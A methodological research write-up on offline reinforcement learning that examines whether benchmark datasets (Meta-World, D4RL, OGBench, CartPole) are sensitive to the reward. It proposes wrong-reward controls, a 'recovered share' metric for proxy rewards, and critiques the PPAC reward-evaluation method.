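Most of their data come from Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. For each task, they trained soft actor-critic online with the environment reward, using three random seeds, and kept everything the agents did during training. They aimed to stop when the success rate was near 50 per cent, but because they checked only every 50,000 steps, the final rate ranged from 32 per cent for sweeping to 78 per cent for pulling a lever. They recorded three more datasets in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks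 such as hopping and walking, where they stopped training when the return was about halfway to its final level.

They then trained IQL on every dataset with the environment reward and with three wrong rewards. The table shows success rates (%) for six of the Meta-World tasks and returns for the last three rows.

| Dataset | Environment reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
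| dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 |
| sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| hopper-hop | 158.0 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| walker-walk | 839.6 | 189.6 | 234.1 | 28.8 |
| humanoid-walk | 250.9 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 1.4 |

The negated reward worked well with IQL on D4RL's hopper-medium-expert but failed almost completely in every case here. These recordings therefore contain plenty of bad behaviour that a policy can learn while staying within the data. Policies trained with zero or random rewards did better, and still opened the drawer in about a quarter of attempts.

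Choi and colleagues also built three "medium-expert" datasets, on which no policy trained with a wrong reward succeeded in more than 5 per cent of attempts. Much less of the data shows an expert doing the task than in D4RL's datasets of the same name. Only 50 of the 600 trajectories show an expert doing the task with the usual object and goal positions. Another 50 show it with other positions, 100 show an expert doing a different task, 200 are random, and 200 come from a policy that acts randomly half the time.

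Knowing the simulator isn't enough to tell whether a dataset is reward-sensitive. On Meta-World's box-closing task, ATAC trained with zero rewards succeeded half the time on Li and colleagues' data, while IQL trained with zero rewards almost never succeeded on Choi and colleagues' data. The experiments used different data and different algorithms, and either difference could explain the gap.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reused the datasets because policies can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. Their algorithm, APPO, trains a policy against a value function that is trained to rate the policy below the recorded behaviour while staying consistent with the learned reward. ATAC, a similar algorithm, often did well with wrong rewards where IQL didn't, so a control run with IQL doesn't show how APPO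 would perform with a wrong reward.

The controls still help interpret Kang and Oh's results. On sweep-into, where the arm has to push a puck into a hole, APPO succeeded in 24.1 per cent of attempts with 500 preference labels and 18.2 per cent with 1,000. With 500 labels, Preference Transformer reached 20.5 per cent and DPPO 23.1 per cent. IQL reached 24.7 per cent with zero rewards and no labels, slightly more than any of these methods, whose scores would otherwise look like partial successes next to the oracle policy's 78.8 per cent.

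### Tasks that the recordings never show

Shin and colleagues instead tried to produce behaviour that nobody had recorded. One dataset shows an agent moving between random points in an open maze. Using preferences between segments of these recordings, they trained policies to circle the maze in either direction, to trace a "2" or a "Z", and to stay near the top. In a second maze, they marked a region for the agent to avoid on its way to the goal, and it learned to take the longer route after 25 further preference queries.

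Their third environment is CartPole, in which a pole is hinged to a cart that slides along a track. They recorded 1,000 random trajectories of exactly 200 steps each, so episode length carries no information. They then trained one policy to balance the pole and two to swing it round like a windmill, one in each direction. The balancing policy kept the pole up for 111.4 steps on average, compared with 23.1 in the recordings. The clockwise policy turned the pole the right way, with the cart in view, for 128.2 steps, and the anticlockwise policy did so for 190.4.

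The two windmill tasks are controls for each other. A policy that didn't depend on the reward would behave the same way in both, and since a step can count for only one direction, its two totals could add up to at most 200. The trained policies' totals add up to 318.6, so the learned rewards must have affected their behavior. Using opposite tasks on one dataset is an easy way to check reward sensitivity, but it doesn't measure how well a policy trained on the wrong reward would do at either task.

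These tasks still lack a reference reward to compare a proxy with. Shin and colleagues counted steps in CartPole and plotted the agent's path in the open maze. A correlation study would first need a reward formula for each behaviour.

### OGBench and recent practice

Many recent papers on offline learning have moved to OGBench, a suite of locomotion and manipulation tasks designed for policies that take a goal as input. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL as saturated since 2024 and uses OGBench instead. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) also describes the full D4RL datasets as saturated, and combines OGBench with D4RL tasks cut down to 10,000 transitions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses only OGBench.

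A dataset is saturated when the best methods all score near the top. This is different from being insensitive to the reward, which means that controls trained on the wrong reward score near the top too. These papers also train on the benchmark's own rewards, so they don't need datasets that can separate good proxies from bad ones.

Studies of proxy rewards use different datasets. Rajaram and colleagues measured correlation and return on D4RL alone. Luu and colleagues used four D4RL locomotion datasets and four Meta-World tasks, and plotted the correlation of two proxies with the environment reward, but their main results include no wrong-reward control. On walker2d-medium-expert, four of their reward-learning methods scored between 103.2 and 109.7 with only 10 labels. IQL scored 106.2 on the same dataset with zero rewards in Li and colleagues' experiment, so these scores alone don't show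 that the learned rewards helped.

OGBench looks promising for comparing proxies. According to *ABI* (2026), its recordings are task-agnostic, and no dataset demonstrates the tasks used for evaluation. Each environment has five evaluation goals, and training with zero rewards gives a policy no information about which one to reach. This reasoning rests only on the design of the data, so researchers should still train policies with wrong rewards before relying on OGBench.

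They should also be careful when using a constant reward as a control. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) explains that the locomotion tasks give −1 at each step before the goal and 0 at the goal, and that success ends the episode. If the training data mark the goal as terminal, a constant reward of −1 is almost identical to the true reward, because the only way to stop losing points is to reach the goal. A run with the constant reward would then do well even on a reward-sensitive dataset. An extra pair of runs without the terminal markers, one with the true reward and one with the constant, would show how much information the markers provide.

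### Oracle and controls first

After choosing a dataset, researchers should fix the algorithm, its settings, the treatment of terminal transitions and the method of rescaling rewards. Choi and colleagues used the same IQL settings for every run, taken from a public code library, and rescaled learned, true and wrong rewards to between 0 and 1. This makes the runs comparable, but on a task like hopper the rescaling also turns every reward into a bonus for staying upright. The controls should therefore include a positive constant reward as well as zero, random and negated rewards.

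Before building any proxy, researchers train the oracle policy and the controls. They should stop the test if the oracle policy does no better than behavioural cloning, because the algorithm then can't use even a correct reward. They should also stop if the oracle policy barely beats the best control.

How far ahead it must be depends on the noise. If training runs have a standard deviation of $s$ and each average covers $n$ runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

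$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Suppose two proxies differ by a quarter of the gap between the best control and the oracle policy, and the researchers want that difference to be at least two standard errors. If the standard deviation across runs is 15 points, they need 8 runs per proxy when the gap is 60 points and 1,152 when it is 5 points.

### The recovered share

To measure how much a proxy contributed, researchers can compute the share of the gap between the best control and the oracle policy that it closes:

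$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{proxy return} - \text{best control return}}{\text{oracle return} - \text{best control return}}.$$

Shin and colleagues' degradation percentage and Li and colleagues' estimate of positive data bias are measures of a dataset. The recovered share measures how well a proxy does on a given dataset. It is 0 if the proxy did only as well as the best wrong reward and 100 per cent if it did as well as the environment reward. It can be negative or above 100 per cent.

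Say the oracle policy scores 80, the best control 20 and the proxy's policy 68. The proxy then recovers $(68-20)/(80-20)$, or 80 per cent, of the oracle's lead over the control. If the best control scores 75 and the proxy's policy 78, the share is $(78-75)/(80-75)$, or 60 per cent. If each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 15 over 8 seeds, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 7.5. The proxy's 3-point lead over the control in the second case is less than half a standard error, so the 60 per cent is not useful evidence about the proxy. In the first case, its lead was 48 points, more than six standard errors.

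The next table shows real cases from Choi and colleagues' results. It gives success rates with 500 labels for a plain Bradley-Terry model and for LiRE, their method based on ranked lists, with the recovered shares in brackets.

| Task | Oracle | Best control | Plain Bradley-Terry | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 (0%) | 49.1 (45%) |
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 13.0 | 9.6 (−5%) | 67.2 (72%) |
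| sweep | 98.3 | 0.4 | 79.8 (81%) | 77.5 (79%) |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 (97%) | 99.4 (99%) |

On sweep-into, the plain model trained on 500 labels did no better than zero rewards. On drawer-open, the gap between oracle and control is wide, but the task is so easy that both learned rewards close nearly all of it. A researcher would need much worse proxies there to see any relationship between correlation and policy quality.

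Picking the best of several noisy controls tends to overestimate its return, because the highest score is probably partly luck. To avoid this bias, researchers can pick the best control using some of the seeds and estimate its return from the others. They should also measure both of the returns that define the gap in their own experiment, because the same method can score very differently in two papers that use the same data. For the plain Bradley-Terry model on box-close with 500 labels, Choi and colleagues reported 10.3 per cent success and Kang and Oh reported 29.1 per cent. On lever-pull, the figures were 50.5 and 79.3 per cent. With differences this large, using a control score from another paper could easily produce the wrong share.

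### Proxies of graded quality

Researchers need many proxies with a range of correlations, and they should produce that range in several ways. Rajaram and colleagues used only one way, reversing labels, with three methods, so correlation was confounded with label noise and method.

Another option is to change the number of labels. Choi and colleagues varied it from 50 to 2,000 on three tasks, and the plain Bradley-Terry model's success rate stayed below 50 per cent on all three. A third option is to change how long the reward model trains. On button-press-topdown, increasing training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the same labels raised the plain model's success rate from 9.6 to 32.9 per cent.

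Researchers can also corrupt the environment reward directly, which gives them more control over the type of error. They could add independent noise to each step, or add a bonus for some unrelated goal. The noise largely averages out over an episode, while the bonus consistently pulls the policy towards the other goal. If both changes lower the correlation to 0.5, but the policy trained with the noise scores 75 and the one trained with the bonus scores 40, the correlation has failed to predict the return. A study with only one type of error would have missed this.

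The set should also include two deliberately difficult proxies. One is a shaped version of the environment reward that has a low correlation with it, and the other has a high correlation but overrates an action that is rare in the dataset. Learned rewards may seldom resemble either, so results should be reported with and without these two proxies.

Five routes with six grades each give 30 proxies. The researchers train several policies on each proxy and average their returns, so that differences between training runs aren't mistaken for differences between proxies. They also record more than one measure of agreement, in case one predicts the return when the others don't. These measures include the correlation over transitions, the correlation over equal-length segments and the accuracy on held-out preferences.

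They then correlate each measure with the return separately for every dataset, because a pooled correlation would mostly reflect differences in how easy the datasets are. Using more proxies makes the estimate more precise. For a correlation of 0.6, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87 with 12 proxies and from 0.31 to 0.79 with 30. A real correlation should also appear within each route. If it appears only when all five routes are combined, differences between the routes may explain it.

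Finally, they repeat the experiment with less pessimism, preferably by weakening the setting in the same algorithm so that little else changes. Strong pessimism can hide a proxy's faults by keeping the policy away from states where the proxy is wrong. If correlation predicts the return only under weak pessimism, it does measure something about the proxy, but strong pessimism keeps that from affecting the return. They also have to rerun the oracle and controls, because with too little pessimism even the correct reward produces a bad policy.

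### Testing without an environment reward

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no environment reward to correlate a proxy with. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) for such cases. It tests whether a proxy can correctly rank a series of policies built from preference data.

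The method assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one expert who is optimal under the unknown true reward, and that all rejected ones come from another, worse policy. It first estimates the expert's values $Q^E(s,a)$ from the preferred trajectories and trains a starting policy to imitate the rejected ones. It then improves this policy $\pi$ in small steps,

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^E(s,a) - \hat V(s)}{\alpha}\right),$$

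where $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $Q^E$ over the actions that $\pi$ would take, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Wang and colleagues prove that each new policy is better than the last if the update is exact.

For example, suppose there are two actions with expert values of 1 and 0, $\alpha$ is 1, and the starting policy chooses the better action 20 per cent of the time. The next three policies choose it 40, 65 and 83 per cent of the time. To test a proxy, the researchers run all four policies from each starting state in the preference data, add up the proxy reward and rank the policies by their totals. If the proxy swaps the order of the best two policies, Spearman's coefficient between its ranking and the correct one is 0.8. PPAC is the average of this coefficient over the starting states.

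Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on halfcheetah and on DoorKey, a grid world in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door. They used five rewards for each task, from the environment reward itself down to a useless one. The table compares PPAC with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which they applied to the same preference data.

| Reward | DoorKey, TAC | DoorKey, PPAC | Halfcheetah, TAC | Halfcheetah, PPAC |
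|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped environment reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| With a small bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| With a large bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (halfcheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC separated the two damaged rewards from the good ones, but TAC didn't. PPAC also gave the shaped reward the same score as the original.

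The scores in the last row are odd. A constant reward distinguishes between policies only by the length of their episodes. Better policies in DoorKey presumably reach the goal sooner and collect a positive constant for fewer steps, which would explain the −0.94. In that case, a constant of −1 would have scored about +0.94, although it contains no more information about the task. Wang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a reward leaves PPAC unchanged, but their proof is for tasks that never end. Episode length can't explain the −0.93 on halfcheetah, where episodes don't end early and a random reward should score close to 0 on average.

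The evidence for PPAC is also thin. It comes from five handmade rewards on two tasks, and the differences in quality between the rewards are large and known in advance. Wang and colleagues assumed the correct order of the rewards and didn't compare PPAC with the returns of policies trained on those rewards, so we don't yet know whether PPAC predicts those returns, offline or online.

Using it on D4RL would raise further problems. Each pair of trajectories must share a starting state, but Kim and colleagues' labellers compared randomly drawn segments. The ranked policies also have to run in a simulator or on a real robot. Because their behaviour lies between the rejected behaviour and the expert's, they may never reach a state that the proxy badly overrates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is evidence that a reward is good only where the trajectories provide coverage.

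Wrong-reward controls can be run without an environment reward if someone can judge the finished policies. Luu and colleagues trained a real robot arm to lift a banana and open a drawer, using 5 and 10 preference labels. In 10 attempts per task, their method succeeded 8 times with the banana and 7 times with the drawer. Behavioural cloning, which is close to a zero-reward control for IQL, succeeded 2 and 4 times. The learned reward probably helped, but with so few attempts, luck could have had a large effect on the results.

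### Are the controls worth the cost?

Controls require training fewer policies than the comparisons they make interpretable. For their main results, Choi and colleagues trained 672 policies, using seven methods on eight tasks with two label budgets and six seeds. Running three wrong rewards as controls on the same tasks with the same number of seeds requires 144 policies, about a fifth as many, and no labels.

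The full test takes more computing. An oracle and four controls with 8 seeds each take 40 runs per dataset, and 30 proxies take another 240. Luu and colleagues report that training with their method, which uses IQL, takes less than two hours. At two hours a run, the first stage would take 80 hours and the second 480, and repeating everything with less pessimism would double both. It makes sense to run the oracle and controls first, because they can rule out a dataset after a seventh of the runs.

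Insensitivity to the reward can be a strength in deployment. Someone who wants a robot to walk will be glad if it walks despite a faulty proxy, and doesn't need a dataset on which reward errors lead to worse policies. But the robot's success isn't evidence for the proxy, and a developer who chose that proxy for its score might reuse it on data where the reward matters.

The controls are also useful in deployment. If a policy trained with zero rewards already performs well enough, paying people for preference labels is unnecessary. But if a dataset produces the same behaviour under any reward, the user can't get different behaviour by changing the reward. In Shin and colleagues' CartPole data, by contrast, changing the preferences reversed the direction in which the pole turned.
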